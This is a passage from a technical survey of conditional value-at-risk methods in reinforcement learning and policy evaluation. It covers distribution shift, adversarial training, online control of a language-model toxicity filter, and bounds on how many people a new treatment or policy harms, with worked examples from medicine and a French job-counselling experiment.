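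Training requires a large set of tasks that already includes the rare kinds, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method only on kinds of task that the model had trained on. The method is therefore most useful to a developer who can collect one large set of tasks and then needs many forecasts from small sets. Unlike importance sampling, it does not deliberately cause many severe failures, which could be dangerous if the model can act in the world.

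### Populations unlike the test

A CVaR guarantee gives some protection when conditions change, although more tests of the same kind can't show how the policy will perform under the new conditions. By the dual formula, the mean return in use is at least the CVaR of the test return at level α if no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely in use as in the test.

Suppose a taxi's return is −20 on a clear day and −60 in snow, and 10% of test trips were in snow. The mean is −24 and the CVaR at α = 0.2 is −40. The guarantee covers any future in which snow is up to five times as common. If half of all trips are in snow, the mean is exactly −40. If 80% are in snow, the mean falls to −52, but the guarantee doesn't cover this case because snow is eight times as common as in the test.

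This protects the average in the new conditions but not the tail. To guarantee the CVaR at level 0.05 when outcomes may be up to four times as likely as before, the developer must bound the test CVaR at level 0.05/4, or 0.0125. With a bound based on the DKW inequality, this takes about 16 times as much data as bounding it at level 0.05.

The protection does not cover events that were impossible in the test. If every test took place in a city without snow, the test probability of snow is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by 1/α, however small α is. A confidence bound accounts for disasters that the sample missed by chance, but only if they could have occurred in the tested conditions.

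Gradual changes can also exceed the limit. Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve and the new city is one standard deviation colder on average. Days four standard deviations below the old average are then 33 times as common, more than the factor of 20 allowed at α = 0.05. Such days are still rare, so the mean falls much below the guarantee only if their outcomes are extremely bad.

### An adversary with a limited budget

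For a policy that acts many times, the same reweighting can be spread over the steps of a run. Chow and colleagues proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) that the static CVaR of a policy equals its average return against an adversary who multiplies the transition probabilities by chosen factors. The product of these factors over the whole run can be at most 1/α, as in the taxi example with heavy traffic and red lights.

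Under nested CVaR, by contrast, the adversary gets the full budget again at every step, which is why nested CVaR can be so pessimistic over long runs.

Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACREL*, turn the result into a training method in which the adversary is a second neural network. At each step:

1. The agent chooses an action.
2. The adversary sees the probabilities of the possible next states and multiplies them by factors no larger than its remaining budget. The new probabilities must still add up to 1.
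3. The next state is drawn from the changed probabilities.
4. The adversary's budget is divided by the factor for the state that occurred. If the adversary had made that state less likely, its budget grows.

If the agent is within ε of the best possible result against the strongest adversary, its CVaR is within ε of the best achievable. Both players maximize ordinary averages, so standard training algorithms work. But the adversary needs access to the transition probabilities, which usually requires a simulator. It can also change only the probabilities of states that could already occur.

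Godbout and colleagues tested the method on a grid where the shortest path to the goal ran beside lava and 10% of moves were random. As the budget rose from 1 to 25 to 100 (α = 1, 0.04 and 0.01), the agent learned to stay further from the lava. The adversary used most of its budget near the start, where the agent was closest to the lava, and kept some in reserve when the agent was far away. The method performed about as well as a distributional method, though some runs of both failed. The evidence on how close the agents came to the best policy is weaker, because the researchers computed that policy with Chow and colleagues' 2015 method, which can select a suboptimal one.

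They also argue that the result is the same whichever player commits first, but this depends on convexity assumptions that many problems violate. In Hau and colleagues' counterexample, the result equals the CVaR only if the agent commits first.

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses the dual formula to train policies that tolerate errors in a model of the environment.

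### Treatment rules from an unrepresentative trial

Sometimes a developer knows that the data come from a different population than the one the policy will serve. For example, people who volunteer for a drug trial may differ from other patients in ways that their records don't show. Lei, Sahoo and Wager (2023), in *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection*, learn treatment rules that allow for such differences. They let recorded characteristics affect participation in any way, because a developer can usually see how these differ in the target population. They limit the effect of unrecorded characteristics with a parameter Γ. If Γ = 2, a patient can be between half and twice as likely to join the trial as the average patient with the same record.

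The worst-case mean for patients with the same record is then a mixture of their mean and their CVaR:

(1/Γ) × mean + (1 − 1/Γ) × CVaR, with α = 1/(Γ + 1)

Suppose that, for patients with a certain record, treatment leads to an outcome of 0, 9 or 12 with equal probability, and no treatment always leads to 6. The mean with treatment is 7. At Γ = 2, the CVaR over the worst third of outcomes is 0, so the worst-case mean is 7/2 + 0 = 3.5. In the most favorable population, the mean with treatment is 9.5.

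Lei and colleagues consider three objectives, which lead to different decisions here:

- Maximizing the worst-case mean favors no treatment, by 6 to 3.5.
- Maximizing the worst-case gain over current practice favors whatever doctors already do, because switching in either direction could make patients worse off.
- Minimizing the worst-case regret, the shortfall from the better option, favors treatment. Treating could cost up to 2.5 compared with not treating, while not treating could cost up to 3.5.

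The worst-case mean can be too pessimistic because it doesn't account for how much a patient might gain. Whatever the objective, the developer has to set Γ by judgment, since the trial has no data on people who did not take part.

### Controlling CVaR as conditions change

A system that keeps receiving feedback can adjust instead of trying to cover every possible change in advance. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, extend their toxicity filter in this way. The system has a setting λ, such as the highest toxicity score an answer may have, and a target for the CVaR of its losses. After each round it observes the loss L and calculates

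s = c + (L − c)+/α

where c is its current estimate of the VaR. This is the expression inside the variational formula, written for losses. The system then makes two updates:

- It changes λ to λ − γ(s − target), where γ is a step size. The filter becomes stricter when s is above the target and looser when it is below.
- It chooses the c that would have minimized the total of s over all past rounds, with a penalty for moving far from the middle of the possible range. The penalty matters less as data accumulate.

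Suppose α = 0.15, the target is 0.1, γ = 0.05 and c = 0.05. A harmless answer with a loss of 0.02 gives s = 0.05, so λ rises by 0.0025. An answer with a loss of 0.5 gives s = 3.05, so λ falls by about 0.15. If c stayed the same, it would take 59 such harmless answers to undo that drop.

Chen and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the realized CVaR of all the losses so far exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T, even if an opponent sees λ before choosing each loss. Methods that control an average loss can achieve an error proportional to 1/T.

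The constant in the bound grows rapidly as α shrinks. For losses between 0 and 1, the main term is about 14/√T at α = 0.15, or 0.14 after 10,000 rounds. At α = 0.05 it is about 109/√T, which is above 1 for the first 11,900 rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing until then. The bound also applies to the whole history, not to each day or user. The system can respond to a new kind of harm only after it has occurred.

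In the toxicity test, a language model answered prompts while the researchers made highly toxic answers more common, either gradually or in sudden jumps. At α = 0.15, the realized CVaR stayed close to the target of 0.1 under both kinds of change and under stable conditions. A fixed cutoff, calibrated on the first 1,000 rounds, was so strict that the CVaR stayed far below the target. Another toxicity classifier supplied the ratings in place of human judges. In practice, people would have to rate the answers as the system ran.

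The second test divided money between US shares and government bonds from 1991 to 2025, with a target of 0.01 for the CVaR of daily losses. The system bought fewer shares during crises such as 2008. Its CVaR over the previous 180 days rose modestly at those times but averaged close to the target. The proof does not fully cover this case because it assumes that the most cautious setting always produces the lowest possible loss. That is true of refusing to answer a prompt, but bonds can also lose money.

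### Uncertainty about the world itself

All these methods make an agent cautious about outcomes that the data show are possible. An agent may also need to be cautious because it has too little data to establish which outcomes are possible.

Suppose a robot can choose between three roads. The detour always returns 5. The icy road, which the robot has driven thousands of times, returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The unmapped road returns the same amount every time, but that amount is unknown. The robot assigns probability 0.9 to its being 10 and 0.1 to its being −20.

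| Measure at α = 0.1 | Detour | Icy road | Unmapped road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| CVaR over possible worlds, with luck averaged out in each | 5 | 7 | −20 |
| CVaR within each world, averaged over worlds | 5 | −20 | 7 |
| CVaR of the return | 5 | −20 | −20 |

The second row is the measure in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, which captures only uncertainty about the world. The third captures only chance, and the last, which Rigter and colleagues used for their taxi, captures both. The distinction matters most when the robot makes many trips. A hundred trips on the icy road would return about 700 in total, while a hundred on the unmapped road would return either 1,000 or −2,000. One trial trip would show which return to expect from the unmapped road, but each trip on the icy road would still be risky, however many the robot had already made.

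These measures need a probability for each possible world. According to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), one of the most popular alternatives is the robust MDP, which needs only a set of possible worlds and maximizes the average return in the worst of them. Because it averages over chance outcomes within each world, it would choose the icy road here.

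*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) combines CVaR with a set of plausible probabilities, called a credal set. The set contains every probability that fits the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one. If a robot has crossed a patch of road five times without crashing, the best-fitting crash probability is 0. With a crash probability of 45%, five safe crossings would still happen about 5% of the time, so a set with a 5% cutoff includes every probability from 0 to 45%. After 100 safe crossings, the upper limit would be 3%.

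The test was a simulated driving task with a fixed dataset. A short route crossed three hazards and ended in a crash about 27% of the time, but had a better average return than a safe detour. An agent that maximized the average always took the short route. An agent that maximized CVaR using the best-fitting probabilities also took it until the data included a crash. The agent with the credal set never crashed, no matter how few observations of the hazards it had. But the only places with little data in this task were dangerous, so the test could not measure what the agent would lose by avoiding unfamiliar places that are safe.

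Löhr and colleagues widen the set when a new image has few similar training examples. On deliberately degraded pathology images, their method's CVaR of loss was no higher than that of any other method they tested, at every level of damage. The method has no formal guarantee, and its results depend on how well the network measures similarity.

### Caution in offline learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely from previously collected data. It is useful where trial and error would be dangerous, but training can't correct the policy's mistakes by trying actions and observing the results. If the data contain no examples of an action in some situation, a learned model may wrongly predict a high return for that action, and training will then favor it.

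In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) use one risk measure for both this problem and ordinary bad luck. They train several neural networks to predict what follows each action. The predictions are mostly similar where data are plentiful and tend to differ where data are scarce. To generate practice runs, the algorithm draws possible next states from all the networks and continues from one of the worst. The policy therefore learns to avoid actions whose results are random or poorly known.

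If both kinds of uncertainty follow bell curves, their variances add. Suppose the value of the next state has a standard deviation of 3 from chance and 4 from disagreement between the networks. The total standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and at α = 0.1 the CVaR is about 8.8 below the mean. With unlimited data the disagreement would disappear, but the CVaR would still be 5.3 below the mean.

Two tasks show the two effects separately. One was to exchange currency before a deadline while the rate varied at random, and the other was to choose drug doses for simulated HIV patients. RAMBO is an earlier method that is pessimistic about its model but averages over chance. Higher scores are better, and CVaR is at α = 0.1:

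| Method | Currency, CVaR | Currency, mean | HIV, CVaR | HIV, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about both | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| Cautious about chance only (one network) | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| Cautious about the model only (RAMBO) | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| Neither | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |

In the currency task, caution about chance accounts for nearly all the improvement in the tail, and it lowers the mean. In the HIV task, caution about the model is enough to improve the tail, and it also raises the mean because it prevents mistakes instead of giving up return for safety. The HIV results for the second and fourth methods varied widely between training runs.

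Disagreement between networks is an imperfect sign of ignorance, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Löhr and colleagues tested earlier credal-set methods, several of which rely on such disagreement, on blood-cell images. As the images degraded, accuracy fell sharply but the credal sets grew only slightly. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar criticism of methods that use the lowest prediction in a group of networks, and proposes structured sets of plausible values instead.

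Rigter and colleagues also chose their algorithm's settings, including its degree of caution, by testing the resulting policies in simulation. A hospital with only old records could not do that safely.

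## Measuring who is made worse off by a new policy

A new policy can improve the outcome distribution at every rank and still harm many people, because the people who are worst off before the change need not be the worst off after it. Suppose that higher outcomes are better again, and that a change affects five people as follows:

| Person | Outcome under old policy | Outcome under new policy | Effect |
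|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 11 | +9 |
| Ben | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| Cara | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Dev | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Eve | 10 | 3 | −7 |

The lowest outcome rises from 2 to 3, the second lowest from 4 to 5, and so on up to the highest. The mean and the CVaR of outcomes at every α therefore rise by 1, even though Dev and Eve are worse off than before.

The last column shows the individual treatment effect, the difference between one person's outcomes under the two policies. Its CVaR is the average effect on the worst-affected fraction α of people. This is −7 at α = 0.2 and −5 at α = 0.4. If everyone had the same rank under both policies, each person would have gained 1, and the CVaR of the effects would be +1 at every α.

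### Why an experiment cannot reveal individual effects

An experiment that randomly assigns people to the old or new policy shows how outcomes are distributed under each. It doesn't show how any one person's outcome would differ between the two, because each person experiences only one policy. A change that harms some people can therefore produce the same data as one that helps everyone equally, however many people take part.

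Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, shows how much can depend on this missing information. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 under either policy, and a person's two possible outcomes have a correlation of ρ. The individual effects then have a standard deviation of √(2 − 2ρ). The worst tenth of a bell curve averages 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, so

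CVaR of effects at α = 0.1 = average effect − 1.75 √(2 − 2ρ)

With an average effect of 0.5, the possibilities include:

| Correlation ρ | CVaR of effects, α = 0.1 | Share of people worse off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.9 | −0.3 | 13% |
| 0.5 | −1.3 | 31% |
| 0 | −2.0 | 36% |
| −1 | −3.0 | 40% |

We can estimate the average effect from the experiment but not ρ, so every row fits the data equally well. Trying both policies on each person in turn would help us estimate ρ only if the first policy had no lasting effect on that person.

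### Bounds from group averages

An experiment can reveal the average effect on people with the same recorded characteristics. Kallus proves that the CVaR of these averages is an upper bound on the CVaR of individual effects.

Suppose 40% of people are over 50 and lose 2 on average under a new policy, while the rest gain 3 on average. The average effect is +1. At α = 0.2, the CVaR of the group averages is −2, so the worst-affected fifth of people must lose at least 2 on average.

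The bound holds because the worst-affected fifth has the lowest average effect of any group of that size, so an analyst who can select people only by age can't find a fifth with a lower average. The variational formula for CVaR gives the same result. Within an age group, some people's effects may be above a threshold b and others' below it. Effects above b don't reduce the shortfall of those below it, so the group's average shortfall is at least as large as the shortfall of its average effect. Replacing each person's effect with their group's average therefore can't lower the CVaR.

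The bound is exact if the policy has the same effect on everyone with the same characteristics. It is also exact if effects vary within these groups but each group's effects all lie on one side of the best b. No better upper bound is possible from the group averages alone.

A lower bound requires a limit on how much effects vary within groups. Kallus derives one for each of several assumptions. In the age example, they give:

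| Assumption about effects within each age group | Lower bound, α = 0.2 | Lower bound, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is within 1 of the group average | −3 | −2 |
| Nobody is more than 1 below the group average | −3 | −3 |
| The standard deviation is at most 1 | −3.15 | −2.24 |

The upper bound is −2 at both levels, so the first assumption determines the CVaR exactly at α = 0.4. The second assumption gives a lower value at that level because nearly everyone over 50 could lose 3 if a few people gained enough to keep the average at −2.

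The standard deviation is the easiest of these limits to justify, because the experiment reveals part of it. If outcomes within a group have standard deviations of s₀ under the old policy and s₁ under the new one, the variance of the effects is

s₀² + s₁² − 2ρs₀s₁

where ρ is now the correlation within the group. If s₀ and s₁ are both 3, the effects have a standard deviation of 0 at ρ = 1, 4.2 at ρ = 0 and 6 at ρ = −1. The last value gives a lower bound that needs no assumption about ρ, though it may be far below the truth.

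### Estimating the upper bound

Prediction errors can make a harmless policy look harmful if we estimate the upper bound in the obvious way, by training a model to predict effects from characteristics and taking the CVaR of its predictions. Suppose everyone gains exactly 1, but the predictions have normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The CVaR of the predictions at α = 0.1 is then about 1 − 1.75 = −0.75.

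Kallus avoids this by using separate data to select people and to measure the effect on them:

1. Divide the data into several parts. For each part, use the others to fit a model of effects and a model of outcomes, and set b to the α-quantile of the predicted effects.
2. In the part held out, select everyone with a predicted effect of b or less.
3. Estimate the effect on each of them with a correction based on their observed outcome.
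4. Average these estimates. If the selected share is not exactly α, use the variational formula to adjust for the difference.

The third step applies the same kind of correction as Fan and colleagues' treatment rules to the difference between the two predicted outcomes. Suppose the model predicts an outcome of 6 under the old policy and 5 under the new one, and each person is equally likely to be under either policy. If a person under the new policy has an outcome of 7, the estimated effect is (5 − 6) + (7 − 5)/0.5 = 3. If a person under the old policy has an outcome of 7, it is (5 − 6) − (7 − 6)/0.5 = −3. These individual estimates are very noisy, but their average is right.

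Even with a poor model of effects, the estimate is a valid upper bound on the average effect in the worst-affected groups, which make up a fraction α of people. A poor model selects a different fraction α, whose average effect can't be lower. It can therefore make the estimate understate harm, but not overstate it. In the example where everyone gains 1, the selected people also gain 1, so the estimate is correct apart from sampling error.

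In a randomized experiment, the bound holds even if the analyst uses a linear model of effects that is known to be wrong and predicts every outcome as 0. With observational data, the bound also requires unconfoundedness and accurate estimates of either the treatment probabilities or the outcomes.

### The French job-counselling study

Kallus applied the method to a large French experiment that Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Marc Gurgand published in 2014. It offered unemployed people standard services, intensive counselling from a public agency, or similar counselling from private agencies. Kallus considered a hypothetical switch from private to public counselling, and the outcome was whether a person found work within six months. People could refuse the counselling, so the effects are those of offering it.

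On average, the switch raised re-employment by 1.22 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.35 to 2.8), which a policymaker might accept, especially if the public programme were cheaper. When Kallus used a wide range of characteristics, including education, work experience, region and reason for unemployment, the CVaR of the group averages was below zero at α = 0.56, with 90% confidence. This means that people with certain characteristics, about 56% of the population, would on average be less likely to find work after the switch.

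This does not mean that the switch would harm 56% of people, because some members of that group would gain and others would have the same result either way. If the average effect is positive and the outcome is simply whether someone finds work, the switch helps more people than it harms, so it must harm fewer than half. Kallus calculated a separate interval at each of 100 levels of α, so the 90% confidence applies to a level chosen in advance, not to one picked after looking at all the intervals.

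When Kallus used only four characteristics (age, dropping out of high school, African national origin and living in the Paris region), the method found no significant risk. A reassuring upper bound may therefore mean only that the analyst recorded too little about people. The lower bound was very close to the upper bound under the assumption that a person's two possible outcomes are perfectly correlated given their characteristics, but the data can't confirm this assumption.

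If the effect model is a linear formula or a decision tree, an analyst can see which characteristics put people at risk and perhaps redesign the programme. Giving each group the programme that works better for it would avoid harming any group on average, but Kallus notes that operational and ethical concerns often rule out such fine distinctions.

### The share of people harmed

For a yes-or-no outcome, a simpler measure is the share of people who would succeed under the old policy but fail under the new one. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the narrowest possible bounds on this share. If half of a website's users click under each design, the new design might affect nobody, or it might lose everyone who clicked before and gain everyone who didn't, so the share harmed could be anything from 0% to 50%.

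Recorded characteristics can narrow the range. If p₀ and p₁ are a group's success rates under the old and new policies, the share of the group harmed is at least p₀ − p₁ (or 0 if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁. Averaging these limits over the groups gives the bounds for the population:

| Group (half of the population each) | Success, old policy | Success, new policy | Share harmed |
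|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 60% | 20% to 40% |
| Second | 30% | 60% | 0% to 30% |
| Everyone, using the groups | 55% | 60% | 10% to 35% |
| Everyone, ignoring the groups | 55% | 60% | 0% to 40% |

The average effect is +5 percentage points, but the policy must harm at least 10% of people. This also gives a better bound on CVaR. The first group's average effect is −0.2, so the earlier method gives an upper bound of −0.2 at α = 0.2. But a yes-or-no outcome can change only by −1, 0 or 1, which gives

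CVaR of effects = the largest of −1, −(share harmed)/α and 1 − (1 − average effect)/α

The CVaR at α = 0.2 is at most −0.5 if the policy harms at least 10% of people, and it is −1 if the policy harms at least 20%.

The share harmed can be known exactly only if, for every set of characteristics, the outcome is certain under at least one of the policies. In the French data, using characteristics raised the lower bound from 0 to a positive number for a change from standard services to either kind of counselling, and for a change from private to public counselling. All three bounds stayed above 0 after allowing for sampling error. However, the characteristics were not very informative, so they narrowed the bounds only somewhat.

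*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) finds that splitting people into two groups is enough to get either the best lower bound or the best upper bound on the share of people harmed, though the two bounds may need different splits. The split for the lower bound separates people with characteristics for which the average effect is negative from everyone else. For outcomes that aren't yes or no, *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) gives the best possible bounds on the share of people whose effect falls below any chosen value.

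Records from ordinary practice can raise the lower bound further. Suppose 30% of trial patients die whether or not they get a drug. The trial alone can't show that the drug harms anyone. But if only 18% die in ordinary practice, where doctors choose who gets it, then at least 12% of all patients would die with the drug and survive without it. Otherwise, withholding it from some patients could not save that many. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) explain this method in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*. It requires the trial patients and the other patients to come from the same population.

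### Choosing policies by individual effects

The rule in *Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare* (Cui and Han, 2023) treats people with given characteristics if a chosen quantile of their individual treatment effects is positive. If the quantile is the median, a majority of them must gain from the treatment, and if it is the 25% quantile, at least three-quarters must. Because the data don't determine these quantiles, Cui and Han choose the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. They also suggest replacing the quantile with Kallus's CVaR to protect the people whom the treatment affects worst.

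Cui and Han tested the quantile rule on the same job-training data as Fan and colleagues. For four of six example workers, the possible range of the 25% quantile included zero, so the data could not show whether the quantile was positive. They then assumed that workers who would earn more without training also tend to earn more with it. This assumption changed the decision for four of the six. For two, the new range did not overlap the old one. An extra assumption can only narrow the true range, so these estimates must contain large errors.

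### Harm relative to the old policy or final outcomes alone

Someone who cares only about final outcomes would adopt the policy that harms Dev and Eve, because its outcomes are better at every rank. The economists Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge argued in 2009 that policymakers should choose according to their preferences over the two outcome distributions. Kallus objects that this treats the policymaker as choosing between lotteries, when the concern should be for the individuals affected.

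Much of the case for counting harm separately comes from medicine. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, interpret "do no harm" as meaning that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. If each person harmed counts 1 + k times as much as each person helped, and treatment has no other cost, the rule is to treat when

average effect − k × share harmed > 0

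In the example with two groups, the average effect is 5 percentage points and the share harmed is between 10% and 35%. With a weight on harm of k = 0.2, the score for treating everyone is between −2 and +3 points, so the data can't show whether treating everyone is better than treating nobody. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore minimize the largest possible loss compared with another policy, such as treating nobody. When they applied this method to a heart procedure, the recommendations varied substantially with the weight on harm and the comparison policy.

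Sarvet and Stensrud point out that if the outcome is death, a rule that gives extra weight to harm will generally lead to more deaths than a rule that minimizes deaths. They also object that nobody can check the harm-weighted rule by observing its results, since it is almost never possible to know whether a patient who died would have survived under the other treatment. They prefer not to take sides, but describe an alternative definition, under which a treatment is harmful if its expected outcome is worse than the alternative's, given what is known about the patient. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they argue that both definitions lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

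In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) give an example where weighting harm more heavily than benefit leads to an absurd decision. A player must choose between a game with a 1/6 chance of death and one with a 1/7 chance. If the outcomes of the two games are independent, switching to the safer game has a 6/42 chance of saving the player and a 5/42 chance of killing the player when the other game would not have. A rule that counts a death caused twice as much as a life saved therefore recommends the more dangerous game.

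The CVaR of individual effects has the same problem. Switching harms 5/42 of players, or about 12%, so the worst-affected tenth all go from living to dying. Gelman and Mikhaeil propose averaging over luck before comparing the options. Each player's chance of survival then rises by 1/42, so nobody counts as harmed. They contrast this with two snakebite antidotes. One fails in the sixth of patients who have a certain gene, and the other fails in the seventh who have a different gene. Switching antidotes has the same effect on the death rate, but the patients' genes determine in advance who is harmed. Extra weight on harm could make sense in this case.

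Kallus's upper bound largely avoids this problem because it uses average effects. If nothing recorded about the roulette players predicts who will die, the bound is +1/42, which correctly shows no harm. A negative bound, as in the French study, means that some recognizable groups have worse prospects, not just that different people would be unlucky.

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend extra weight on harm by reinterpreting the roulette numbers. Suppose cash bail would prevent 14% of defendants from being rearrested before trial but cause 12% to be rearrested who otherwise would not have been. A judge might reasonably release people without bail, because harm the state causes seems worse than harm it fails to prevent. Koch and colleagues also show that averaging over luck first doesn't give a unique answer, because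 two formulas that agree whenever outcomes are certain can give opposite recommendations once probabilities replace the outcomes.

Another objection is that preferences based on harm can go in circles. Suppose there are three equally common types of people and three policies:

| Policy | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Two-thirds of people gain from switching from policy A to B, two-thirds from B to C, and two-thirds from C back to A. Majority voting would therefore cycle through the three policies forever, even though all three produce the same distribution of outcomes. A rule that rejects any change with a negative CVaR of effects at α = 1/3 would instead keep whichever policy came first, because every switch makes at least a third of people worse off.

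Koch and colleagues reply that such preferences are consistent and satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory if each option's description includes what would have happened under the alternatives. Cycles can appear when a decision-maker compares two policies at a time and looks only at final outcomes. Scoring each policy against all the others at once removes the cycle, and the three policies above then tie.

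Even a consistent preference may be impossible to apply, because the data don't show how each person's outcomes under different policies are related. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) shows that the scores that avoid this problem are sums of separate terms, one for the outcome under each policy. With only two policies, any such score ranks them the same way as some score based on final outcomes alone. A policymaker who wants harm to change the choice between two policies therefore usually has to rely on bounds or on assumptions that an experiment can't test.
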